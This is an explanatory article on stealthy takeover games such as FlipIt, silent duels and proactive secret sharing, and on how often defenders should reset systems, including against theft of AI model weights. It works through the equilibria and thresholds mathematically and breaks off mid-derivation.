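# Stealthy takeover games and periodic resecuring, applied to AI model weights

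## Background: hidden intrusions, stolen weights and the games of timing before 2011

Stealthy takeover games are mathematical models of a contest over something that two sides can each seize in secret, such as a password, a signing key, a server or a whole company network. The attacker breaks in, the defender takes control back, every move uses resources, and neither side sees the other's moves as they happen. Security researchers built these games to work out when defenders should act. In *FlipIt*, van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) phrase the defender's problem as "How regularly should I clean machines?" A company that cannot tell whether an intruder is inside its systems still has to decide how often to change its passwords and keys and rebuild its machines from clean copies. Doing so every hour would cost too much, but never doing so would let an intruder stay indefinitely.

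*Resecuring*, or a reset, means any move by the defender that returns a system to a trusted state, whether or not anyone has found an intrusion. A company that resets only after an alarm gets no protection from an intruder who doesn't set one off. Van Dijk and colleagues quote a senior official of the US National Security Agency who said that even the NSA assumes intruders already hold parts of its systems.

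### Weights, footholds and copies

The most valuable thing an intruder can take from a company that builds large AI models is usually the *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Most of what the developer has paid for, including months of computing and a great deal of trial and error, is preserved only in these numbers. To run the model, a computer turns a text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights in a fixed order, and turns the result back into text. The program that does this is short compared with the weights, and much of it is public. So anyone who has the weights, a description of how they fit together and enough suitable chips can run the model without an account, the developer's filters or the developer's knowledge. People do the same with permission, on their own machines, when a developer publishes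 an open-weight model. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

An intruder's *foothold* is hidden access to the developer's systems, such as an engineer's stolen login or a malicious program on a server. Resecuring can end a foothold that nobody has noticed, because the old login stops working and the rebuilt server no longer contains the program. A *copy* is a complete set of the weights in the attacker's possession, and changing every password in the company does not affect it. An attacker needs a foothold to make a copy, but not to keep it. Most of the theory that follows is about footholds, and it no longer applies once an attacker has a copy, because resecuring cannot take the copy back.

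### Some game theory

*Three Way Duels* (Ha, 2019), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, describes a small game that illustrates nearly all the terms needed later. Four houses hold valuables worth 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 euros. A burglar picks one house to rob and a police officer picks one to watch. If they pick the same house, the burglar gets nothing.

A *strategy* is a complete plan of play, which may involve chance. "Rob the 1,000-euro house" is a strategy, and so is "toss a coin to choose between the two richest houses". A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a particular opposing strategy. If the officer always watches the 1,000-euro house, the burglar's best response is to rob the 500-euro one. A strategy is *dominated* if some other strategy does better whatever the opponent does. Robbing the 100-euro house is dominated by the coin toss, which earns at least 250 euros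 on average wherever the officer stands.

In a *Nash equilibrium* each side's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing alone. In this game's equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The officer goes to the 1,000-euro house two times in three and to the 500-euro house otherwise. The burglar goes to the 500-euro house two times in three and steals about 333 euros on average. An officer with a fixed habit would lose more, because the burglar could plan around it.

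The remaining term, *Poisson process*, describes chance events that no player chooses. It is the simplest model of successful break-ins, which it treats as arriving at random at a constant rate. The chance of a break-in tomorrow is the same however long it has been since the last one. If an attacker gains four new footholds a year on average (an invented figure), the probability of gaining none in $t$ years is $e^{-4t}$, or about 37% for a quarter of a year.

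### Duels at RAND

Games of timing, in which players choose when to act under threat, are older than computer security. *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize* (Alpern and Howard, 2017) dates the first extensive study of them to 1948–1952 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US military. The mathematician David Blackwell, who was involved, described the original problem in an oral history for the University of California, Berkeley. Two people walk towards each other, each with a gun and a single bullet. They may fire whenever they like, but must keep walking afterwards. An early shot will probably miss, but a duellist who waits may be hit first.

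*A Bomber-Fighter Duel* (Bellman and Blackwell, 1949) studies a military game of timing in which a fighter with one burst of rockets attacks a bomber that fires back intermittently.

Suppose the duel lasts from time 0 to time 1, and a shot at time $t$ hits with probability $t$. In the *noisy* duel, each side hears the other fire, so a duellist who fires first and misses will lose, because the opponent will wait until time 1, when a shot is certain to hit. Firing first at $t$ therefore wins with probability $t$, while letting the opponent fire first at $t$ wins with probability $1-t$. Ha works out that both duellists should fire at $t = 1/2$, when these probabilities are equal. Before then, each would rather the other fired, and a duellist who plans to wait longer gives the opponent a reason to fire just before the planned time. If one duellist hits with probability $t^2$ instead of $t$, both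 still fire at the same time, but later, at about $t = 0.62$.

In an interview quoted in a 2003 classroom sheet, *David Blackwell and the Theory of Duels*, Blackwell described his next step: "Then I got the idea of making each gun silent." In the *silent* duel, a duellist who is still standing does not know whether the opponent has fired and missed or has not fired yet.

Firing at $1/2$ now fails. An opponent who knows of the plan fires a moment earlier. The planned shot then wins the duel only if the opponent misses and it hits, which happens about a quarter of the time, while the opponent wins about half the time and the rest are draws. Any other fixed time before the end has the same weakness to a shot just ahead of it, and waiting until the end is no better. The solution is a random firing time. It never comes before $t = 1/3$, and from then on it follows the probability density

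$$f(t) = \frac{1}{4t^3}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{3} \le t \le 1.$$

Alpern and Howard give the same formula with distance in place of time. The density is weighted toward earlier times, so the shot comes before the halfway point with probability 5/8. Averaged over all firing times, the probability of a hit is exactly 1/2.

That average explains where the $1/3$ comes from. Consider an opponent who fires early, at some $t$ below $1/3$. The early shot wins with probability $t$. If it misses, which happens with probability $1-t$, the opponent still has to face a shot that hits half the time. Counting a win as $+1$ and a loss as $-1$, the early shot is worth

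$$t - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(3t-1),$$

which is negative until $t = 1/3$. From $1/3$ onwards the density balances things so that every firing time is worth exactly zero to the opponent, who gains nothing from knowing it.

A fixed firing time is a disadvantage only when neither duellist can hear the other fire and both can time their shots finely. The best plan is then to choose the time at random from a probability distribution. The classroom sheet includes a silent duel in which the duellists can fire only on whole seconds from one to six, and there, always firing at three seconds guarantees at least an even result. An opponent who wants to fire first must do so by two seconds, when a shot hits only a third of the time, which is too rarely to gain an advantage.

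RAND's researchers generalised the silent duel quickly. RAND's *M. A. Girshick* listing includes a 1949 memorandum on duellists with arbitrary accuracy. Blackwell told the Berkeley interviewer that people had understood the results and taken an interest in them, but that he knew of no practical applications.

A duel also ends with the first hit, whereas someone whose password is stolen can set a new one and carry on. The theft of model weights is like a duel in this respect, because a developer cannot undo it once someone else has a copy. Stealthy takeover games hide each player's moves from the other, as the silent duel does, but they let a player who loses control regain it.

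### Renewing the shares of a secret

Cryptographers came to periodic resecuring from a different starting point, *secret sharing*, which splits a secret such as a key into $n$ pieces held on different machines. Any $k$ of the pieces reconstruct the secret, and fewer than $k$ reveal nothing. But given ten years, a patient intruder may get into every machine in turn and collect all the pieces without ever controlling many machines at once.

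Ostrovsky and Yung (1991), in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, were the first to study an intruder that moves between machines. In each round of their model, the intruder controls a fixed fraction of the machines and may pick different ones the next time, so every machine can eventually be compromised. A machine that the intruder leaves is rebooted from clean software and given fresh random numbers. They proved that if the fraction is small enough, the network can keep a database both correct and secret indefinitely by continually re-randomising the machines' shares of the data and erasing the old ones. In 1995, *Proactive secret sharing*, by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, turned the idea into an efficient scheme in which the machines periodically renew their shares without changing the secret.

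An example with two shares shows why renewal helps. Suppose the secret is 42 and all sums are modulo 100, so we keep only the last two digits.

| | Machine A | Machine B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 17 | 25 | 42 |
| Second period | 77 | 65 | 142, so 42 |

Between the periods, the machines agreed on a random number, 60. Machine A added it to its share, machine B subtracted it, and both erased their old shares and the 60. An intruder who reads A in the first period and B in the second holds 17 and 65, which add up to 82. That sum differs from the secret by the random number. Since the random number could equally well have been anything from 0 to 99, so could the secret, and the intruder has learned nothing about it.

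This protection depends on each machine erasing its old number. If machine B had kept its old 25 on disk, the same intruder would have found it in the second period, added it to 17 and recovered 42. Ostrovsky and Yung stress that protection against a moving intruder is impossible if machines cannot erase parts of their memory.

This is already periodic resecuring against an unseen attacker, and it is a strong defence for a secret that several machines can hold in pieces. It leaves two gaps. First, the theorem assumes that recovery keeps pace with infection. The model assigns no cost to a reboot or a break-in, so a defender with a budget cannot use it to decide how often to reboot. Second, an intruder who reads both machines in the same period learns the secret, 42, and later renewals do not help because they deliberately leave the secret unchanged.

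### RSA and the loss of everything at once

In 2011 intruders broke into RSA, a security company whose customers used its authentication tokens to control who could log in to their systems. According to van Dijk and colleagues, the ultimate aim was reportedly to steal military secrets or intellectual property from those customers. They treat the breach as an example of an *advanced persistent threat*, a well-funded intrusion that people direct by hand and keep hidden for a long time. Three of the four researchers worked at RSA's own research laboratory.

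The fourth was Ronald Rivest of MIT, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method from which the company took its name. On 15 August 2011 he gave a talk at CRYPTO, a leading annual cryptography conference, titled *Illegitimi non carborundum*, mock Latin for "Don't let the bastards grind you down". Rivest (2011) compared most cryptography to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940, because cryptographers work hard to make good keys and distribute them properly, then assume that the attacker will not steal them.

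Rivest listed secret sharing and proactive cryptography among the partial remedies. Both tolerate the theft of some key material, but with few exceptions they assume that the attacker cannot steal all of it at once, so Rivest said this research "just moves the line in the digital sand a bit". In the talk, he called for models in which the attacker takes the whole key and the owner does not notice.

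If the attacker can always take control, no defence is perfect, and the defender can only take control back by moving again. That means choosing a new password, reinstalling the software on an infected computer or, in another of Rivest's examples, sending more soldiers to a mountain pass. Each of these moves takes resources, and the defender cannot see when one is needed, so the remaining problem is deciding when to move. Rivest used the rest of the talk to present a game he had devised for this problem with Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels and Alina Oprea.

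## FlipIt, 2011 to 2013: how often to resecure when neither side sees the other

The game in Rivest's talk was FlipIt. Van Dijk and colleagues circulated a full paper on it in February 2012, and the *Journal of Cryptology* published the final version in 2013. Later researchers have changed many of its rules, but they often start from a simple case in which both sides move at regular intervals. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which adds an insider to the contest, also starts from this case.

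### The button and the light

Van Dijk and colleagues explain the rules with an example in which the attacker and the defender each have a control panel with one button and one light, and neither can see the other's panel. Time is continuous, so either may press at any moment. Pressing always puts the presser in control of the resource. The presser's light flashes if the other player had control. If the presser already had control, the light stays dark and the press is wasted. In this example, a player earns one point for each second in control and loses one point for each press.

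The defender in FlipIt can't see the attacker's presses, so it has to press now and then just in case, and some of those presses will inevitably be wasted. A defender who could see the attacker's presses would answer each one immediately and waste none. The defender starts in control at time 0, two presses at the same instant cancel out, and neither player may press infinitely often in a finite time.

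A single press can stand for many actions. When the resource is a company's whole network, the attacker's move is a campaign that ends in a thorough breach, and the defender's move is to patch every machine, change every password and reinstall the critical servers. Control is all or nothing, so the game doesn't model a partly compromised network.

The *move costs*, $k_0$ for the defender and $k_1$ for the attacker, are measured in units of time in control. Suppose (with invented figures) that a full reset costs a company \$50,000 and that a day in control of its network is worth \$10,000 to it. Then $k_0$ is five days. The attacker's move cost is calculated the same way, but from the value the attacker places on control. Merlevede, Grossklags and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exponential Discounting in Security Games of Timing* that a player who values control twice as highly as the opponent,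 and pays the same price per move, has half the move cost. So $k_1$ can be small even when breaking in is expensive, if the attacker values control highly enough.

Let $G_i(t)$ be the time that player $i$ has spent in control up to time $t$, and $n_i(t)$ the number of moves that player has made. The player's *benefit* is the long-run average

$$\beta_i = \liminf_{t\to\infty}\frac{G_i(t)-k_i\,n_i(t)}{t}.$$

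The lim inf, roughly the lowest level to which the running average keeps returning, is there for schedules whose average never settles. When it does settle, the benefit is simply

$$\beta_i = \gamma_i - k_i\alpha_i,$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the player's *control share*, the long-run fraction of time in control, and $\alpha_i$ is the *move rate*, the average number of moves per unit of time. Nothing that happens in a finite stretch of time affects a long-run average, which is harmless for passwords but a serious flaw when a single loss is permanent.

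In the basic game in Rivest's talk, a player who pressed learned all earlier moves. By the 2013 article, the default had changed so that a player learns nothing useful by pressing, not even what the light would show. Such a player is *non-adaptive* and could write out all their move times before the game begins. The results below are about players of this kind. An attacker who finds out when the defender last moved is much harder to deal with.

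### Regular intervals on both sides

Many real schedules are regular. Merlevede and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's "Patch Tuesday", the fixed day on which the company releases security updates. An attacker who knew the interval between resets and the time of the first one could move just after every reset and hold the resource almost permanently. In the *periodic game*, each player therefore makes the first move at a random time within the first interval, then moves at equal intervals. Van Dijk and colleagues call this playing periodically with a random phase.

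Suppose the defender resets every 10 days and the attacker moves every 40 days. Each 10-day interval between resets has a one in four chance of containing an attack, and never contains two because attacks are 40 days apart. If an attack comes, it is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so the attacker has control for half the interval on average, until the next reset. The attacker therefore has control for a quarter of a half, or an eighth, of the time.

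In general, whenever the defender moves at least as often as the attacker ($\alpha_0 \ge \alpha_1$), the attacker's control share is

$$\gamma_1 = \frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_0}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{\alpha_1}{2\alpha_0},$$

and the benefits are

$$\beta_0 = 1-\frac{\alpha_1}{2\alpha_0}-k_0\alpha_0, \qquad \beta_1 = \frac{\alpha_1}{2\alpha_0}-k_1\alpha_1.$$

If the attacker is the faster player, the same argument with the roles swapped gives the defender a control share of $\alpha_0/(2\alpha_1)$. Merlevede and colleagues study a version of the game in which players discount future payoffs, and they obtain the same shares as the discount rate goes to zero.

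These shares are averages over the random starting times, and a single game can turn out much worse. If both players use the same interval and the attacker starts just after the defender, the attacker has control nearly all the time throughout the game. Van Dijk and colleagues solve this by having a player draw a new random phase at moves 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which brings each game's long-run result to the average. In his talk, Rivest instead assumed small timing errors that make the two schedules drift past each other.

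### The square-root rule

Suppose for the moment that the defender knows the attacker's rate and that it won't change. Resetting more often reduces the attacker's control share, but by less and less, while the cost of resets grows in proportion to their number. The defender's benefit is highest where one more reset saves exactly what it costs. Setting the derivative of $\beta_0$ with respect to $\alpha_0$ to zero gives

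$$\frac{\alpha_1}{2\alpha_0^2}=k_0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha_0=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_1}{2k_0}}.$$

For example, if an attack comes every 50 days and each reset sets the defender back by the equivalent of one day in control, the best rate is $\sqrt{0.02/2}=0.1$ per day, or one reset every 10 days. The attacker then has control 10% of the time and the resets take away the equivalent of another 10%, which leaves the defender a benefit of 0.8. The two losses are always equal at the best rate, so a defender who loses much more to resets than to intrusions is resetting too often, and one who loses much less is resetting too rarely.

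Because of the square root, the best reset rate is also fairly insensitive to the attack rate. If attacks become four times as frequent, one every 12.5 days, the defender should reset only twice as often, every 5 days. A defender who has to guess the attack rate will therefore make a smaller error in the schedule than in the guess.

The derivation assumed that the defender is at least as fast as the attacker, so the answer is valid only if $\sqrt{\alpha_1/(2k_0)}\ge\alpha_1$, or equivalently $\alpha_1\le 1/(2k_0)$. If the attacker is faster than this, the defender does best by never resetting. A slower defender who takes back control keeps it, on average, for half of the attacker's interval. If half the interval is shorter than $k_0$, every reset loses value, however the defender spaces them. In the example, where $k_0$ is one day, this happens when attacks come less than two days apart.

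Rivest's slide gives the advice as "don't play(!)". A sensible reading is that resets at that price are no use against that attacker, and that a company should spend the money on making resets cheaper or break-ins harder rather than give up its network.

### When both sides choose

The attacker can do the same calculation, with $k_1$ in place of $k_0$, so we can look for the Nash equilibrium.

With unequal costs, the players can't both be following the square-root rule. The rule applies to a player who is at least as fast as the opponent, so it could apply to both only if their rates were equal, and the rates come out equal only when the costs are. One player must therefore be the slower one. Say it is the attacker, whose benefit we can write as

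$$\beta_1=\alpha_1\left(\frac{1}{2\alpha_0}-k_1\right).$$

The bracket is the average profit on one attack, which is half of the defender's interval minus the cost of the move. It doesn't depend on how often the attacker moves, so if it is positive, the attacker wants to move more often and won't stay the slower player. If it is negative, the attacker wants to stop. An attacker who continues at a steady, slower rate must therefore make zero average profit per attack, which requires $\alpha_0=1/(2k_1)$. By the square-root rule, this is also the defender's best rate only if $\alpha_1=2k_0\alpha_0^2=k_0/(2k_1^2)$. That is slower than the defender's rate only when $k_0<k_1$, so the slower player is the one whose moves cost more.

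Theorem 1 in the paper by van Dijk and colleagues gives the equilibrium for all three cases:

| Move costs | Defender's rate $\alpha_0$ | Attacker's rate $\alpha_1$ | Defender's benefit | Attacker's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_0<k_1$ | $1/(2k_1)$ | $k_0/(2k_1^2)$ | $1-k_0/k_1$ | 0 |
| $k_0=k_1$ | $1/(2k_0)$ | $1/(2k_0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $k_0>k_1$ | $k_1/(2k_0^2)$ | $1/(2k_0)$ | 0 | $1-k_1/k_0$ |

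Both the talk and the article work through the case $k_0=1$ and $k_1=1.5$. With time in days, the defender resets at rate 1/3, or every three days, and the attacker moves at rate 2/9, or every four and a half days. The attacker is in control for $(2/9)/(2/3)=1/3$ of the time, and the defender for the other 2/3. The defender's benefit is 2/3 minus 1/3 for resets, which leaves 1/3. The attacker's benefit is 1/3 minus $1.5\times 2/9=1/3$ for moves, which leaves 0.

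The player with the higher move cost earns a benefit of zero because that player's moves only break even. In the example, an attack has a cost equal to a day and a half of control and wins a day and a half on average. The attacker can still do harm, being inside the system a third of the time. For a defender worried about what an intruder might read or change, the relevant measure is the attacker's share of control, which is $k_0/(2k_1)$ in the first row of the table. To reduce that share to 5%, the defender needs a reset cost that is a tenth of the attack cost.

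Oddly, when resets cost less than attacks, the defender's equilibrium rate depends only on the attacker's cost. If the cost of a reset in the example is halved, the defender still resets every three days, but the attacker slows from a rate of 2/9 per day to 1/9, or one attack every nine days. As with the burglar and the police officer, each side's choice has to keep the other's options in balance. The attacker earns zero at every rate between 0 and 1/3 and has no reason to prefer 2/9, so the equilibrium is an unreliable forecast of how often a real attacker would strike. The break-even rate $1/(2k_1)$ is still important for other reasons.

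### Why regular intervals are best against an uninformed attacker

In a *renewal* strategy, a player draws each waiting time independently from the same probability distribution, as when moves follow a Poisson process. Van Dijk and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that regular intervals with a random phase beat every other renewal schedule with the same average rate, whatever regular or renewal schedule the opponent uses.

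Rivest explained the idea with buses. If buses come every 10 minutes on average, a passenger who turns up at a random time waits an average of 5 minutes when the buses are regular, and longer when they aren't, because more passengers turn up during the long gaps. The intruder is like the passenger, and the next reset is like the bus. Suppose half of a defender's intervals between resets last 2 days and half last 18. They average 10 days, but the long ones make up 90% of the time, so nine break-ins out of ten happen during a long one. The average intrusion lasts $0.9\times 9+0.1\times 1=8.2$ days, compared with 5 days if the defender reset exactly every 10 days.

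The proof turns this into a short argument. The defender is in control whenever the last reset is more recent than the last attack. Looking at a random moment, let $f(y)$ be the probability density of the time $y$ since the last reset, and let $S(y)$ be the probability that the last attack was more than $y$ ago. Then the defender's control share is

$$\gamma_0=\int_0^\infty f(y)\,S(y)\,dy.$$

The defender's schedule affects only $f$. Since $S(y)$ never rises as $y$ grows, the defender wants to concentrate $f$ on small values of $y$. But with $\alpha_0$ resets a day on average, the chance that one fell in a particular short period of length $dy$ is $\alpha_0\,dy$, so $f$ can't exceed $\alpha_0$. The best possible $f$ equals $\alpha_0$ until the total probability reaches 1, at $y=1/\alpha_0$, and is zero afterwards. A regular schedule has exactly this $f$, because the last reset was at most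 one interval ago and every time within the interval is equally likely.

A second equilibrium in Rivest's talk suggests how much a defender gains by moving at regular intervals. The move costs are again 1 for the defender and 1.5 for the attacker, but both players now move as Poisson processes, the defender at rate 6/25 and the attacker at 4/25. The defender has control 60% of the time. The benefits are 0.36 for the defender and 0.16 for the attacker. (The slide prints 0.24 for the attacker, but the benefit formula gives 0.16.) If the defender alone switches to regular intervals at the same rate, and so at the same cost, the integral above gives it control about 73% of the time.

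The attacker has the same incentive to move at regular intervals. Once both players do so and adjust their rates, their benefits return to 1/3 and 0, and each is worse off than when both moved at random. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by making a choice that hurts both if both make it. Rivest noticed a similar pattern in how fast the players move. When a move costs each player 1 and both move at rate 0.1, each has a benefit of 0.40. If only one player doubles their rate, that player gets 0.55, but if both do, each gets 0.30.

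Theorem 4 still holds if the players know each other's rates, but it covers only renewal schedules. Rivest conjectured but did not prove that regular intervals are also the best reply to a renewal schedule among all non-adaptive schedules. More importantly for anyone setting a password policy, the theorem assumes the attacker doesn't know when the last reset happened. If the attacker does know, regular resets become a weakness because the attacker can predict the next one.

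### The rate at which attacking stops paying

In the first row of the equilibrium table, the attacker breaks even on each attack. If the defender resets any faster, the attacker makes a loss. This reset rate is therefore a *drop-out threshold*, and we can derive it without using the equilibrium.

Take a defender who resets at regular intervals of length $\delta_0=1/\alpha_0$, and an attacker who doesn't know when the resets fall. On average an attack gives control for at most half an interval, $\delta_0/2$, and it costs $k_1$. It therefore loses value whenever

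$$\frac{\delta_0}{2}<k_1, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad \alpha_0>\frac{1}{2k_1}.$$

Attacking twice in the same interval only increases the attacker's losses, and attacking less often reduces them but never yields a profit, so a rational attacker stays out completely. With $k_1=1.5$ days, any interval shorter than three days is enough to keep the attacker out. If an attack uses resources worth only one hour of control, the resets must come less than two hours apart.

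A defender who resets just above the threshold keeps control all the time, at a cost of about $k_0/(2k_1)$. This is worthwhile whenever $k_0<2k_1$, so deterrence can be worthwhile even if a reset costs somewhat more than an attack. To deter an attacker who learns the time of each reset and moves straight after it, the defender has to reset twice as often, at rate $1/k_1$, because that attacker controls the whole interval between resets instead of half of it.

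### Announcing the rate first

Under Theorem 1, the defender in the example with costs 1 and 1.5 gets a benefit of only 1/3. Resetting slightly more often than every three days would drive the attacker out and raise that benefit to nearly 2/3. Why doesn't the defender do so?

If the defender is free to change the reset rate, no pair of rates that deters the attacker entirely can be an equilibrium. Once the attacker has gone, every reset is wasted, and Merlevede and colleagues prove that the defender's best response is to stop resetting. But then a single break-in would last forever, so the attacker has reason to come back.

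Theorem 5 of van Dijk and colleagues avoids this problem by having the defender first announce a rate and stick to it. The attacker learns the rate, but still not the phase, and chooses the best response. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, game.

Suppose the defender announces a rate below $1/(2k_1)$. The attacker replies according to the square-root rule with $\alpha_1=\sqrt{\alpha_0/(2k_1)}$, which is faster than the defender. The defender's control share is then $\alpha_0/(2\alpha_1)$, and the benefit works out as

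$$\beta_0=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_0k_1}{2}}-k_0\alpha_0.$$

This is never more than $k_1/(8k_0)$, a value that it reaches at $\alpha_0=k_1/(8k_0^2)$. If the defender instead announces a rate just above $1/(2k_1)$, the attacker stays out and the defender's benefit is just below $1-k_0/(2k_1)$. Comparing the two shows when deterrence is the better choice:

| Move costs | Defender announces | Attacker replies | Defender's benefit | Attacker's benefit |
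|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1<(4-\sqrt{12})\,k_0$ | $k_1/(8k_0^2)$ | $1/(4k_0)$ | $k_1/(8k_0)$ | $1-k_1/(2k_0)$ |
| $k_1\ge(4-\sqrt{12})\,k_0$ | just above $1/(2k_1)$ | 0 | just below $1-k_0/(2k_1)$ | 0 |

The defender should deter the attacker if an attack costs more than $4-\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.54, times as much as a reset. Below that ratio, the defender does best to tolerate an intruder most of the time. For example, with $k_0=1$ and $k_1=0.4$, the defender resets every 20 days, the attacker attacks every 4 days, and the defender has control only a tenth of the time.

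In the example with costs 1 and 1.5, the defender announces a rate just above 1/3 and the benefit rises to almost 2/3, twice the equilibrium value. Spending on resets hardly changes, and the whole gain comes from the attacker staying away instead of being in control a third of the time. Commitment also helps a defender whose moves cost more than the attacker's. With $k_0=1.5$ and $k_1=1$, the defender's equilibrium benefit is zero by Theorem 1, but announcing a reset slightly more often than every two days raises it to almost 1/4.

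All this relies on the defender knowing $k_1$, and overestimating it does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the defender believes that an attack costs 1.5 days and announces resets slightly less than three days apart, but an attack really costs 1.2 days. Attacking is then profitable, and the attacker's best reply is to attack about every 2.7 days. The defender's share of control falls from 100% to about 45%, and the benefit falls from nearly 0.67 to about 0.11. If the defender instead resets every 2.4 days when every three days would have been enough, the benefit is still about 0.58. Real defenders are always unsure of the attacker's costs, so they should reset somewhat more often than their best guess suggests.

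### Advice for defenders

Van Dijk and colleagues advise designers to assume that attackers will repeatedly gain complete control of a system, including its secret keys. The defender in FlipIt can recover from this because their next move always restores full control. The advice depends on that assumption, which fails if a rebuild leaves a hidden way in. The researchers suggest a variant in which each move succeeds only with some probability, but don't analyse it. The assumption also fails for things that an attacker can take away and keep. When the researchers apply FlipIt to whole networks, they limit it to attackers who want lasting control and exclude those on a one-time mission.

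The FlipIt researchers also advise defenders to change passwords and restart servers often enough to make the attacker give up. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers (Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues), recommends this especially for resources so valuable that losing control even briefly would be a disaster. The advice depends on every attack taking as much effort as the first, and on the attacker stopping when the effort is no longer worthwhile. An intruder who can get back in through the same unpatched flaw needs far less effort the second time.

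Saving deterrence for the most valuable resources is also difficult, because attackers may value them highly too. The threshold is $1/(2k_1)$, where $k_1$ is the cost of an attack divided by what a day in control is worth to the attacker. If the attacker values the resource as highly as the defender does, $k_1$ is small and the resets have to be very frequent. Deterrence is easiest for resources that matter a lot to the defender and not much to anyone else.

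The researchers advise making the defender's moves cost much less than the attacker's. Against any fixed attack schedule, a lower reset cost always helps, since the defender could keep the same schedule at a lower total cost. The researchers have high hopes for *virtual machines*, which are computers simulated in software. Bowers and colleagues note that an operator can restore one from a clean saved version in a couple of minutes, whereas a physical machine needs a full wipe and a reinstallation of all its software. They also suggest secret sharing, which multiplies the attacker's cost by the number of servers if rebuilding the key requires every piece.

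FlipIt treats the two costs as independent constants, which is doubtful for automatic rebuilds. Restoring a server from the same saved version every night takes the defender little effort, but it also restores any flaw that let the attacker in the night before, so the next break-in may be easy too. To get the full advantage of easy resets, the defender has to change something that the attacker must then work to discover again, such as a password, a key or the flaw itself.

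## Attackers who learn the schedule: random resets, passwords and keys

Anyone who has stolen a password can try logging in to find out whether its owner has changed it. If the company makes everyone choose a new password every 90 days, an attacker who learns one change date can work out all the later ones. Regular resets did well in the basic game only because the attacker never learned when they happened. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore also study a *last-move attacker*, who learns on each move exactly when the defender last moved.

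### Striking just after each reset

Suppose the defender resets at regular intervals of length $\delta_0$. The last-move attacker moves once, learns the date of the last reset and from then on strikes immediately after every reset. The defender regains control only for an instant each time. In the long run the attacker has control all the time, and the benefits are

$$\beta_0=-\frac{k_0}{\delta_0},\qquad \beta_1=1-\frac{k_1}{\delta_0}.$$

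In the earlier example, a reset cost one day of control, an attack cost a day and a half, and the defender reset every three days. Against a last-move attacker, this schedule gives the defender a benefit of $-1/3$ and the attacker $1/2$. The defender would lose less by never resetting.

A regular schedule deters this attacker only above the higher drop-out threshold, $\alpha_0>1/k_1$, because each attack gains a full interval of control instead of half of one. In the example, the resets must come less than a day and a half apart, and the defender's benefit is just under $1-k_0/k_1=1/3$, compared with almost $2/3$ against an uninformed attacker. If a reset costs more than an attack, deterring a last-move attacker costs more than control is worth.

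### Resets at random times

Now suppose the defender resets as a Poisson process with rate $\lambda$, so the waits between resets are exponentially distributed with mean $1/\lambda$. The attacker still learns the date of the last reset, but in a Poisson process that date doesn't help predict the next one.

Theorem 6 of van Dijk and colleagues shows that a last-move attacker's best reply is to strike at regular intervals or to stay out. After each strike, the attacker has control and the next reset is as unpredictable as before, so the same wait is best each time.

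We can work out how long that wait should be. If the attacker has just struck, the probability of still having control $t$ days later is $e^{-\lambda t}$. With strikes $\delta$ days apart, the attacker's average time in control per strike is

$$\int_0^\delta e^{-\lambda t}\,dt=\frac{1-e^{-\lambda\delta}}{\lambda}.$$

Dividing by $\delta$ and subtracting the cost of the strikes gives

$$\beta_1=\frac{1-e^{-\lambda\delta}}{\lambda\delta}-\frac{k_1}{\delta}.$$

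Setting the derivative to zero gives Theorem 7, which says that the best interval satisfies

$$e^{-\lambda\delta}(1+\lambda\delta)=1-\lambda k_1.$$

At this interval, the attacker's benefit equals $e^{-\lambda\delta}$, the probability of still having control when the next strike is due. If the attacker postpones a strike by an hour, they gain an hour of control with probability $e^{-\lambda\delta}$, but everything that follows comes an hour later, so they lose an hour's worth of the average benefit. The best time to strike is when the expected gain equals this loss, which makes the average benefit $e^{-\lambda\delta}$.

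The equation has no solution once $\lambda\ge 1/k_1$. At that rate, even an attacker who strikes once and waits as long as possible gets only $1/\lambda$ days of control on average, which is no more than the strike cost. The reset rate needed for deterrence is therefore the same as for regular resets, but random timing limits the damage when the defender resets too slowly to deter.

This helps a defender who is unsure of the attacker's costs. Suppose the defender resets every 1.5 days on average, believing that an attack costs 1.5 days, when it really costs 1.2. If the resets are regular, the last-move attacker has control permanently and the defender's benefit is $-0.67$. If they are random, the attacker's best reply is to strike about every 4.5 days. The defender then keeps control 68% of the time, and the benefit is slightly above zero.

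Random resets give the defender a smaller benefit than regular ones, though, if the attacker knows the average rate but never learns any dates. With costs of 1 day for the defender and 1.5 days for the attacker, a defender who announces regular resets gets a benefit of almost $2/3$, while one who uses exponential intervals gets at most $1/3$. The better choice therefore depends on whether attackers can tell when a reset has happened. Bowers and colleagues advise defenders to hide this where they can, for example by not keeping a log of when a system was cleaned.

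The game is symmetric, so the same theorem also applies to defenders. Bowers and colleagues point out that if the attacker's moves follow a Poisson process, the defender should reset at regular intervals, even if each reset reveals exactly when the last break-in happened. Break-ins that depend on luck, such as an employee eventually opening an infected attachment, roughly follow such a process.

### Choosing the average rate

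Theorem 8 deals with a defender who commits to exponential intervals and picks the average rate, knowing that the attacker will find it out and reply as in Theorem 7. Let $z=\lambda\delta$, the average number of resets between two strikes. Theorem 7 then gives $\lambda=\left(1-(1+z)e^{-z}\right)/k_1$, and the defender's benefit is

$$\beta_0=1-\frac{1-e^{-z}}{z}-\frac{k_0}{k_1}\left(1-(1+z)e^{-z}\right).$$

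The first fraction is the attacker's control share and the last term is the cost of the resets. The derivative is zero where

$$\frac{e^z-1-z}{z^3}=\frac{k_0}{k_1}.$$

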